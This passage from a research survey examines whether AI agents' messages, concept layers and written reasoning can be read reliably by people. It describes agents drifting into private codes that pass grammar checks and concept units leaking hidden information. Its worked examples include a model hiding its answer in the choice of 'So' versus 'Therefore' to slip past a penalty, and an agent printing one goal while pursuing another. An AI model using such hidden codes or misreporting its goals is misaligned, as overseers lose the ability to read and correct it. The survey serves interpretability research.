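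The effect on decodability is smaller. Agents with the influence reward matched their symbols to their own actions more consistently than agents without it. But a symbol from a set of seven or nine means nothing to a person who hasn't studied the agents, and because the listener keeps learning, agents can earn as much reward with a private code as with one that people can understand. The reward also encourages the speaker to communicate only the parts of its state that change the listener's next move.

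### Recovering a code from the agent's actions

The decoder doesn't have to be another player. Hayat, Singh and Namboodiri (2019), in *InfoRL*, trained a second network for the purpose. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random code, such as a number between 0 and 1, and gives it to the agent along with its observations. The second network sees the agent's state and action at each step and tries to guess the code. The agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

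R_env(s, a) + λ R_post(Q′(s, a), c),

where *c* is the code, *Q′* is the second network's guess, and R_post is higher when the guess is closer. Training alternates between improving the agent on this reward and improving the second network's guesses.

This is the trained decoder from the variational bound, except that it guesses from one state and action instead of a whole episode. The bound that Hayat and colleagues start from scores the whole episode, which takes a lot of compute and gives the agent only one reward to learn from. The change gives the agent a reward at every step, but probably little reward for differences that show up only over many steps.

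The experiments used simulated robots. A four-legged robot earned the same reward for moving away from its starting point in any direction, and it learned to use the code to choose the direction. Two walking robots used it to set their speed. A robotic arm with two, three or four equally good targets reached for a different one depending on the code.

The agent can't earn more reward by making the code more predictable, because the experimenter draws it. But this also means the method reveals only a choice the experimenter made for the agent, not a goal the agent learned by itself. A person also has to run the robot with several codes to find out what they mean, since a code such as 0.3 doesn't suggest a direction. Hayat and colleagues modified each environment so that many behaviours earned equal reward, which meant that being informative didn't reduce the agent's reward.

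### When a message moves the listener the wrong way

A message can strongly influence a listener and still make it worse at the task. *Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition* (Wu, 2021) trained a speaker and a listener that both see two pictures of coloured objects. Only the speaker knows which picture is the target. It sends a description of up to 15 words, and both agents earn a reward if the listener picks the target.

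Wu's method tries to reduce the uncertainty about the message *M*, given the speaker's history *T* and the listener's action *A*:

H(M | A, T) = H(M | T) − I(M; A | T).

Lowering the entropy H(M | T) makes the message more predictable from the speaker's situation. Predictable messages need not be in English, so whenever this entropy exceeds a threshold, the program prompts a person for the message they would send and trains the speaker to imitate it. Raising the mutual information makes the message more informative about what the listener will do. To raise it, the speaker gets a reward for each word based on how much that word shifts the listener's probabilities, much like the influence reward.

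With 270 human descriptions, the speaker learned to name the colours of the object and the floor. More descriptions didn't teach it to say where the object was, but the mutual information reward did. In one example, where the objects differed in colour, the word "purple" had by far the largest effect on the listener.

Wu then compared different combinations of rewards. Mutual information together with the task reward did best. Mutual information alone did worst, even worse than training on human descriptions without either reward. Wu attributes this to mutual information being high whenever the message affects the listener's choice, even if it leads the listener to the wrong picture. Adding the task reward favours messages that help the listener choose the right one.

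This is hard to reconcile with the claim that influence through messages is harmless. Wu's method also trains the listener on task reward, so the listener should have learned to ignore misleading messages or to reverse them. Perhaps the speaker kept changing how it used messages while the listener was trying to learn their meaning. Wu's listener also had no other information, whereas an agent in Cleanup could use its own view of the map. Each result comes from a small number of games, so neither establishes a general rule. But a designer can't assume that rewarding informative messages is enough to make agents perform the task well.

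Wu also replaced the listener with people. A lower threshold makes the program ask for human descriptions more often. At thresholds of 40, 30 and 20, people picked the right picture 70%, 79% and 86% of the time. With no human descriptions, they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the trained listener did best at the highest threshold, with a success rate of about 77%. Training with more human descriptions therefore helped people understand the messages but made them worse for the other agent. Choosing a speaker by the agents' score would have meant picking the one that people understood least.

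### Keeping the words and changing their meanings

Starting with agents that already speak English doesn't solve the problem. Agents trained on task success keep using human words but gradually use them in ways that people don't, which is called language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this with two translation systems, one that translates French into English and another that translates that English into German. They first trained both on ordinary translations. They then rewarded the French-to-English system according to how much probability the English-to-German system gave to the correct German sentence, and kept training the English-to-German system on the English it received.

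They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the words match a reference translation. The table shows the scores for the English messages and the final German translations. The language model and image rewards are countermeasures described below. For these results, the language model was trained on image captions.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
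| Ordinary translations only | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Further training of the German system only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Further training of both, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward plus language model | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Task reward plus language model and images | 26.2 | 27.9 |

With task reward alone, the German score rose by about 8 points and the English score fell by about 15. Most of the German improvement did not require drift, since training the German system alone raised the score to 22.4. One message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. It left out "man", but the German translation still included "mann". In another run, the English system used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the reference had "child". No training text used the word that way, so the systems must have developed this usage during training.

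A reader would notice something wrong with those messages, but drift can be harder to spot. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) used a picture game similar to Wu's, with cartoon scenes of two children. They distinguish structural drift, where the grammar breaks down, from semantic drift, where words no longer fit the picture, such as "tree" for the ground. They also describe pragmatic drift, where the listener interprets a message differently from how a person would.

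To isolate pragmatic drift, one experiment let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When the speaker learned only how to choose among captions, the trained listener picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the trained listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, but the listener still picked the right one. The two agents had presumably settled on some extra meaning, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture.

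Checking an agent's messages for grammar and accuracy can fail to catch a private code. Every caption in this experiment would have passed such a check. Lazaridou and colleagues found the problem only because they compared the trained listener with people.

### Tying messages to human language

Countermeasures to drift restrict how words can change their meaning. Lee and colleagues added to the reward the probability that a separate language model assigned to each English message. This encouraged fluent English, but fluent messages could still leave out details, as when the old man's black jacket became "a jacket". The researchers then added a reward for messages that a separate model could match to a photograph of the scene. With both additions, the English score returned nearly to its original value. This did not reduce task performance, since the German score was higher than with task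 reward alone. The restrictions may have helped because they left the systems with a smaller and more stable set of possible messages to search.

Lazaridou and colleagues went further and kept the task reward from changing the language. They trained a model to write captions, froze it, and had it propose 20 captions for each target picture. The reward affected only which caption the speaker chose. With the best version of this method, people picked the right picture 86% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary captions. A speaker that learned from the game alone, with no human language, reached 98% with its own listener and 50% with people. The weakness of using a frozen model is that the speaker can't say anything the model doesn't propose.

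Another option is to freeze the listener, which corresponds to freezing the decoder to the public dictionary. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions, froze it and used it to reward several kinds of speaker. With people, one speaker's score rose from 81% to 86% and another's from 69% to 75%, but a third's fell from 71% to 68%. The speaker that scored 86% with people scored 93% with the frozen listener. The agents' score therefore overstated how well people understood the speaker, because some of what it had learned worked on the frozen listener but not on people.

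Supervised training can also teach the speaker what words mean. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), the speaker alternates between playing a picture game and learning the conventional names of objects, which encourages it to use those names in the game. In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment, a large language model supplies the messages to imitate, so people don't have to label them. But the agent's messages are then judged against what the language model would say in the agent's place, which might differ from what the agent has computed.

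A more recent experiment supports grounding agents' communication in human language. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to act and also to produce and interpret descriptions of what they observe. These agents outperformed ones that invented their own communication across various tasks. They also cooperated better with new partners and developed more informative internal representations. An invented code can work well between agents that trained together, but a new partner has to learn it first, while agents trained to use English already share a language.

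People can do some of the learning instead. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) found that human partners learned agents' symbols faster and better when a prototype-based method produced them than when each was an arbitrary separate token. It therefore makes sense to measure how long people take to learn a code as well as whether they can.

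### Predicting sentences about the state

An agent can also learn from language without sending messages. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary agent an extra output and trained it to predict a five-line description of its situation. The description gives the agent's position and heading, the goal, the current subgoal, its last action and whether that brought it closer, and what it is carrying. The simulator generates the correct description at each step, and the agent never sees it as an input. The training loss is the usual reinforcement learning loss plus the average error over the description's 90 tokens, only 24 of which ever vary.

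Nasir and colleagues tested this on 60 puzzles on a nine-by-nine grid, with ten training runs for each, comparing the new agent with an identical one without the extra loss. The agent sees only a five-by-five window, isn't told the goal or the rules for turning objects into new ones, and gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds. Both agents did equally well on the 15 puzzles where the target object is already on the grid. The extra loss helped on all 15 puzzles where the agent has to create the object by walking around and picking things up, and then reach it or hold it. It also helped on 40% of the puzzles where the agent has to create an object and put it beside another, but neither agent could solve the rest. Both failed on the hardest 15, which require lining objects up along the way.

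The most useful lines described where the agent was. On one puzzle where the full description helped, an agent that predicted only its position and last action did well, while one that predicted only the goal and subgoal earned a return of about 0.1. This is awkward for decodability because an overseer would usually care most about the goal.

Nasir and colleagues trained classifiers to read particular facts from the agents' activations and measured how many bits of correction the classifiers needed as they saw more data. A fact that needs fewer bits is easier to extract. The extra loss increased the information about the agent's surroundings in its activations and made that information easier to extract. Classifiers needed fewer bits to tell whether the target was in view and which subgoal the agent had reached. The ordinary agent's activations gave almost no help with the subgoal.

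Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tried to separate these effects in a simpler setting. In one task, an agent and a random process take turns, in no fixed order, adding binary digits to a number. The agent earns a reward if the final number is divisible by 5, so it has to keep track of the remainder to play well. When the agent was trained on reward alone, a linear classifier could read the remainder from its activations with an accuracy 14 percentage points better than always guessing the most common one. When the agent also saw a hint that gave away the remainder on 10% of steps and was random otherwise, the advantage rose to 38 points. Training it to predict the hint as well raised this to 47 points, but improved its reward only from 90% to 93% of the best possible. Most of the gain in readability came from seeing the hint.

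Reading a fact from an agent's activations doesn't show that the agent acts on it. Allchin's method includes an editing test for this, like the one Bush and colleagues ran on their Sokoban player. Nasir and colleagues report no such test. They describe the predicted sentences as a readable account of what the agent believes, but the labels mostly describe the simulator's state. Only the label for whether the last action brought the agent closer comes from the agent's own estimate of its future reward. The goal label always gives the puzzle's goal, even if the agent is pursuing something else. If someone trained the CoinRun agent this way, the simulator would supply the coin as the goal on every step, and the agent could learn to print "the goal is the coin" while still running past it to the end of the level.

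## What happens when a layer is made to consist of named concepts?

In the CoinRun example, the agent's moves wouldn't depend on the goal it printed. A concept bottleneck model is a network meant to prevent this. Each unit in one of its layers stands for a concept that people have named, and the network computes its output from those units alone. If the units do represent the concepts they are named for, a person can read from them what the output depended on.

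### From input to concepts to output

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to convert an ordinary network. The method resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. The first part of the network, *g*, turns an input *x* into concept predictions ĉ = g(x). The second part, *f*, turns those predictions into an output, ŷ = f(ĉ). Training requires concept labels for the examples, but the finished model needs only the input.

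Suppose such a model grades arthritis from knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using three concepts, and that *f* is

grade = 0.2 + 1.2 × narrowed joint + 0.9 × bone spur + 0.5 × calcification.

For one patient the model predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for the three concepts, which gives a grade of 2.05. A radiologist notices that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and sets that unit to 0. The grade drops to 1.33. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It lets an expert correct the model, and it also shows how much the output depended on the spur. (It doesn't show what removing a real spur would do for the patient.)

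They compare three ways to train the two parts. Joint training minimises

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where *y* is the correct output, *cⱼ* is the true value of concept *j*, and λ sets how much concept accuracy matters relative to the task. With λ at 0 this is an ordinary network. Sequential training fits *g* to the concept labels first and then trains *f* on *g*'s predictions, which is roughly what joint training does when λ is very large. Independent training fits *f* to the true concept labels, so *f* doesn't receive *g*'s predictions until the model is in use.

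Koh and colleagues tested these on knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The x-ray column gives the root-mean-square error in grade points.

| Training | X-ray error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
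| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network plus concept loss | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The named layer did not make predictions on the x-rays worse, probably because the concepts come close to defining the grade. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the independent and sequential models had error rates 6 to 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the joint model's was about 2 points higher.

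The model in the last row predicts the concepts as a side task, much as an agent might receive an auxiliary reward for describing its state. It was the most accurate on birds. But changing its concept predictions doesn't change its output, because the model doesn't compute its output from them.

Training a network on the concepts also made them easier to recover. Linear classifiers that read the bird concepts from an ordinary network were wrong 9.3% of the time, while the bottleneck models' units were wrong about 3% of the time. The bottleneck models also made fewer errors when the backgrounds changed. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, the ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%.

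Interventions helped in most cases. Replacing two x-ray concepts with their true values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten concepts were replaced, as expected, because its *f* had learned from true values. But a joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, which suggests that its units encoded more than the concepts they were named for.

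### What 0.83 can mean that 0.79 doesn't

A concept prediction is usually a probability or some other continuous number, and its exact value can carry information that the concept's name does not. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. Its concepts describe the tumour under the microscope, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers.

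Suppose that half of the cancers have spread, that the choice between two treatments depends only on this, and that the images contain some sign of it. One of the concepts is "high-grade tumour", which is true of 81% of images of a certain kind whether or not the cancer has spread. The concept loss is lowest if the unit outputs 0.81 for all of them. But the unit could output 0.83 when the cancer has spread and 0.79 when it hasn't. Both values mean "probably high-grade", so a test of concept accuracy would not detect the difference, but *f* can use it to tell whether the cancer has spread, which is a full bit of information.

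With the usual cross-entropy losses, this code raises the concept loss by only about 0.0013 nats per image and lowers the task loss by 0.69 nats. It would therefore lower the joint training loss for any λ below about 530. A smaller gap between the two values would raise the concept loss even less.

A doctor who looked at the layer would see a probable high-grade tumour in both cases and couldn't tell why the recommendations differed. If the doctor confirmed the high grade by setting the unit to 1, the recommendations could get worse, because *f* might respond as if the cancer had spread and recommend the same treatment for everyone.

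Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to *f* destroys this particular code. Models that round concepts this way and train their two parts independently are called hard concept bottleneck models. Parisini and colleagues treat them as free of leakage by construction.

A unit may predict its named concept accurately without using the part of the input that shows it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used interpretability methods to trace concept predictions back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it. The bird labels may encourage this. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so if most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. A network could then recognise a crow by its beak and predict black wings without using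 the wings at all, and rounding would not prevent this.

### Adding a penalty for everything else

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the term "bottleneck" is misleading. The concept loss requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

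Their remedy is an information bottleneck for each unit. They penalise I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that unit *Zⱼ* carries about the input beyond what the concept *Cⱼ* already gives. To estimate it, they predict the unit's value from the concept label alone and add

γ Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

to the training loss, where *q* is that prediction and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the prediction is simply +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty becomes the squared distance between the unit's value and this target. The unit also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

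The penalty and the noise together make codes like the one in the cancer example hard to use. On a log-odds scale, 0.79 and 0.83 are about 0.26 apart, and the noise would reduce the information they carry from one bit to about 0.01 bits. A model could make the code readable again by moving the two values further apart, but the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target. The fixed targets also give an expert a value to enter when correcting a concept. Koh and colleagues had no such targets for birds, so they used the 5th and 95th percentiles of what each unit had produced in training.

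To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant facts off the concept list and calculated how much the units reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the true concepts gave. The table shows two of their five datasets. Shapes3D contains simple pictures of objects in a room. The task is to name the shape, and the omitted facts are the floor and wall colours. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, for which they used 64 of 143 attributes as concepts and omitted the rest.

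| Model | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| With weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| With medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| With strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

These results are better evidence that ordinary concept bottlenecks leak than that the penalty fixes the problem. On CIFAR-10, the concept bottleneck leaks almost as much as a network with no concepts, and even the strong penalty removes very little of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is difficult on varied data such as this.

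On Shapes3D with a weak penalty, measured leakage is only 2.5%, but accuracy is still 100%, whereas variants that restrict *f* to the concepts themselves get about 30%. The units must still be passing on the shape, which is what the model has to predict and isn't on the concept list. The leakage measure can miss this entirely because it is based on wall and floor colours.

The penalty did little harm to concept accuracy. On birds, it fell from 96.3% without the penalty to 95.8% with the strongest one. The penalty also made interventions more reliable. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased an ordinary concept bottleneck's errors, while models with a weak or medium penalty generally improved the most. Almudévar and colleagues say that the loss of task accuracy should not count against their method, because it means the model relies less on unnamed information. Their explanation is fair,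 but few people would want to use a model that identifies the right shape 30% of the time.

### Two scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage about the answer directly. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

The score compares how much the predicted concept reveals about the correct answer with how much the true concept does. Suppose an x-ray counts as abnormal if it shows a bone spur or a narrowed joint, and each occurs in half of all x-rays, independently of the other. The answer then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true spur label provides 0.31 of those bits, or 38%. If the exact value of the spur unit reveals the whole answer, the score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. In an experiment with a similar "or" task and λ at 0.01, the values of the first concept's unit looked more like the answer than like the concept.

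The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

This score is positive if spurs and narrowed joints are unrelated in patients but the two units rise and fall together. Averaging each kind of score over concepts gives one number per kind for the whole model.

Parisini and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict what happens under interventions. They took the accuracy of a separately trained *f* on the true concepts and subtracted the accuracy of the model's own *f* after replacing all the model's concepts with the true ones. A difference of zero means that the model's *f* uses the true concepts as well as the separately trained one does. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this loss in accuracy and the concepts-task score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically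 significant in all eight. The correlation with the interconcept score ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five. The weakest results came from real photographs of skin lesions, where a correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

Ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem at all. On one dataset, two models that differed only in λ both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When all their concepts were set to the true values, one model's answers stayed correct, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points.

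A low λ is one cause of leakage, but raising it doesn't bring the scores to zero, and values above about 10 can make training fail. Leaving relevant concepts off the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using an *f* too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. For example, if *f* can only add up weighted concepts but the answer depends on a particular combination of them, training tends to store the combination in the units. This is a problem for designers because a simple *f* is the easiest for people to understand.

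Representing each concept with more numbers than it needs also encourages leakage. Concept embedding models, the extreme case, represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass *f* a blend of the two. They are often nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But their accuracy on birds stays about the same when 90% of the concepts are removed, so the concepts probably don't account for most of it.

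### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks this research has drawn the wrong lesson. People can rarely list every concept a task depends on, and labelling them all is expensive. When the list is incomplete, I(Y; X | C) is above zero, meaning that the input contains information about the answer that the true concepts lack. A model that uses only the concepts loses that information and some accuracy.

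Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage but controlling where it goes. Leakage is "benign" if the representation splits into a part that holds the concepts, which interventions change, and a remainder that supplies whatever the concepts leave out. An added loss penalizes task errors made after every concept is set to its true value. This encourages the model to use the concepts as given and to keep the extra information where interventions don't overwrite it.

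The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, trained independently, had only those 22 units. The other had 500 additional unnamed units and was trained with the extra loss. The larger model identified 73.3% of the birds and the smaller one 47.6%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, ranking a photograph with a given attribute above one without it roughly 94% of the time. The larger model also remained more accurate under interventions.

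Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two copies of the small model trained from different starting points. Without the extra loss, they shared only 2.0. By the usual measures, the leaky model was as interpretable as the clean one and much more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual claim that leakage harms interpretability is unfalsifiable unless critics define interpretability.

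The small model is decodable in the sense that a reader who knows its 22 concept values and its weights can work out every prediction it makes. The same reader can't do this for the larger model, which also has unnamed units. At least a quarter of the time, the larger model correctly identified a bird that the small one got wrong, and the unnamed units are the obvious explanation. Comparing the five largest weights could easily miss their contribution, since 500 weights of 0.05 add up to five times as much as five weights of 1. Switching off the unnamed units and counting how many predictions changed would be a more direct test.

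Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept list can only partly explain any model's predictions. This seems to confuse explaining a model's output with explaining which species a bird belongs to. The 22 concepts fully explain the small model's output, including its mistakes, even though they don't fully explain the species. An overseer who wants to know why a model did something needs an explanation of its output.

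Good performance under interventions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the extra loss trains the model on nearly the same test. Parisini and colleagues found a related problem in concept embedding models, which are trained with interventions. On two of five datasets, the list of numbers for a concept's true value carried more information about the answer than the list for its false value. Correcting a concept could therefore improve the output by selecting the more informative list, even if the model made little use of the concept.

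Still, the defence is right that removing all leakage is often unrealistic. Parisini and colleagues advise designers whose concepts are incomplete, and who can't add more, to conclude that the task doesn't suit this approach, which would rule out a great many tasks. The location of the leak also matters. Readers will think the explanation is complete if the leak is in the gap between 0.79 and 0.83, but if it goes through 500 units marked "other", they at least know that something is missing and can try to measure how much. Almudévar and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, an extra unnamed variable that would let the named units stay free of leakage. The two sides disagree more about whether to call the result interpretable than about what to build.

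### Named concepts in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) puts the concept layer near the end of a language model. For text classification, ChatGPT proposed 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. A separate model scored how well each concept matched each text, and those scores served as labels. The table compares two versions of the resulting model with an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The first column of figures is for the version that uses the scores unchanged, and the second is for the version that corrects them first.

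| Dataset | Concepts, raw scores | Concepts, corrected scores | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction uses each example's true class. ChatGPT had proposed a separate list of concepts for each class, and the correction sets every concept from the wrong class's list to zero. A negative review that praises the food would get a zero for "amazing flavours", because that concept is on the positive list. The corrected labels therefore carry information about the class beyond what the concept names mean, which is close to the definition of concepts-task leakage. With the correction, the concept layer seems to lower scores very little. The raw scores, which drop by about 1 to 5 percentage points, may better show the layer's effect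 without this leakage.

The units still largely responded to their concepts. When Sun and colleagues removed the "overpriced" unit from the Yelp model, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of these as complaining about prices. The other 21% presumably activated the unit for another reason, unless the checking model misclassified them.

Writing text is harder, because no short list of concepts is enough to choose the next word. So when Sun and colleagues converted Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, they placed a layer of unnamed units beside the named ones. The named units covered only the dataset's own categories, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. To keep the unnamed layer from encoding these categories too, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the category from that layer, and trained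 the layer to make the classifier give each category equal probability.

Adversarial training made the named units much more useful as controls. For news, turning up one unit produced text in the intended category 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the training. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, the figures were 76% and 21%. Without the training, most of the information about the category evidently bypassed the named layer. Some may still bypass it, since a linear classifier can't detect information stored in a more complicated form.

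Sun and colleagues report that the quality of the writing stayed about the same, which looks generous for Yelp reviews. They measured quality by perplexity, or how surprising the text was to the original Llama model, where lower is better. On Yelp reviews the concept model scored 13.0 and an ordinary fine-tuned model 6.6, a difference of nearly one bit per token. News also got worse, from 12.5 to 18.3, while DBpedia improved slightly. The sentences are probably still fluent, since they point out that broken text can score around 500. Readers also learn little from the named units about what the model is going to write. They can learn that the next paragraph will be about sport, but everything else passes through the unnamed layer.

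### What would change for an agent

Unlike these models, an agent that has to choose a sequence of moves would need concept labels for its plans as well as for what it observes. For the Sokoban player, a concept layer could be the board of labelled arrows from the first section. The simulator can supply the positions of the boxes, but not where the agent plans to push them. Labels for these plans would have to come from the agent's later moves, as they did for the classifier that Bush and colleagues trained. The labels would then change as the agent learned, and the agent could lower its concept loss by choosing plans that are easier to predict.

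The agent can also bypass the layer through its memory. If the arrows sit only between the agent's memory and its next move, they account for that move, but the 6,144 numbers in memory can still carry information the arrows don't show forward to later moves. The designer could make the memory pass through the arrows too, but the agent would then have to recompute everything else from the board at each step. That might be acceptable in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, but probably not in a game where the agent has to remember what it saw earlier. The arrows would also need to be discrete, with one of four directions or none for each square. Otherwise the agent could use an arrow's exact strength to pass on information about a different box.

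## What happens when the answer must be derived from written text alone?

Concept layers depend on a list of concepts that someone draws up in advance. Text needs no such list, and language models already write out their reasoning before they answer, in a form that people can read. But this chain of thought isn't a bottleneck in an ordinary language model, because the model can draw on everything earlier in its input, including the question, when it picks each word of its answer. It can write three paragraphs of reasoning and then answer from the question alone.

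In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2025) remove the question before the model answers, so it must derive the answer from its written reasoning alone.

### Removing the question

The model reads the question and writes a text of limited length, such as 100 tokens for a school maths problem. The program then deletes the question, and the same model has to answer from the text alone. The text is therefore the whole state of a Markov process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state.

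A frozen copy of the original model also writes a text for the same question and tries to answer from it. The reward compares the probabilities that the two give to the correct answer:

R = ln π_θ(answer | text) − ln π₀(answer | baseline text),

where θ stands for the weights in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. If the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the trained model gives it 60%, the reward is ln 6, or about 1.79 nats. The frozen copy never changes, so its term only adjusts for how hard the question is. Apart from that adjustment, training raises the same kind of lower bound on mutual information as before, with the answering model as the decoder. But the variable it decodes is the correct answer from the dataset, and the reward doesn't depend on the model's private state.

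The weights affect the reward in two ways, because the same network writes the text and answers from it. By the product rule, the gradient of the expected reward is

E[R ∇ ln u_θ(text | question) + ∇R],

where u_θ is the probability that the model writes that text. The first term makes the model more likely to write texts that earned a high reward. The second leaves the text as it is and makes the model better at answering from it. In practice, the program standardises the rewards within each batch, so that each text competes with the others. When Viteri and colleagues compared rewards with a running average instead, training collapsed on two of their datasets and accuracy fell to zero.

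A further penalty, with a weight of 0.1, applies when the model writes text that the frozen copy would be unlikely to write. Viteri and colleagues argue that this discourages private codes, which tend to look peculiar, but it does less against codes that look ordinary. Suppose the frozen copy would begin its last sentence with "So" or "Therefore" equally often, and the trained model learns to use "So" for even answers and "Therefore" for odd ones. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence between the two models, which is a penalty of only 0.07 after weighting. An answering model that can use the code gains up to 0.69 nats, so the gain can exceed the penalty (leaving aside how the program rescales rewards). However, a code adds nothing if the text already gives the answer in plain English, and most of these tasks leave enough space for that.

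The second gradient term trains the reader along with the writer, which removes another safeguard, the frozen reader. An earlier version of the paper kept the reader frozen, and its three runs on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, reached 58%, 63% and 69%. Freezing the reader therefore need not be a severe handicap, although those runs also allowed longer texts.

### Accuracy with and without the question

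The main experiments used the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the untrained model with two trained versions, one that answers from its text alone and one that answers from both its text and the question. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems. Each addition problem has fifteen numbers below 100.

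| Dataset | Untrained | Text alone | Text and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Addition | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Both trained versions did far better than the untrained model, partly because they learned to use the available space. On one addition problem, the untrained model used all its tokens on general advice, such as adding the numbers in groups, and never started the sum. The trained model kept a running total and stated the correct answer, 761, then wrote filler until its tokens ran out.

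The comparison between the last two columns is more informative. Viteri and colleagues put the average gap at about 3 to 4 points in their abstract, which understates how much the restriction can lower scores. The gap on MMLU is 13.2 points and accounts for nearly three-quarters of the average, while the average gap over the other four datasets is only 1.2 points. The 6.2-point gap on GSM8K also looks real, since the margin of error is under 3 points for each figure, but the differences on the remaining three datasets are too small to mean much. Perhaps a model often disregards a faulty text when it can look back at the exam question, which the restriction prevents.

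These gaps depend on the details of training and the choice of model. Without the second gradient term, the text-only model scored 62.2% on GSM8K, almost as high as the model that could see the question, but its accuracy fell to 46.6% on MMLU and 81% on addition. Another variant, which didn't normalise rewards, scored 62.8% on MMLU, closing more than half the gap. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, went from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K with the restriction but scored only 0.5% on addition.

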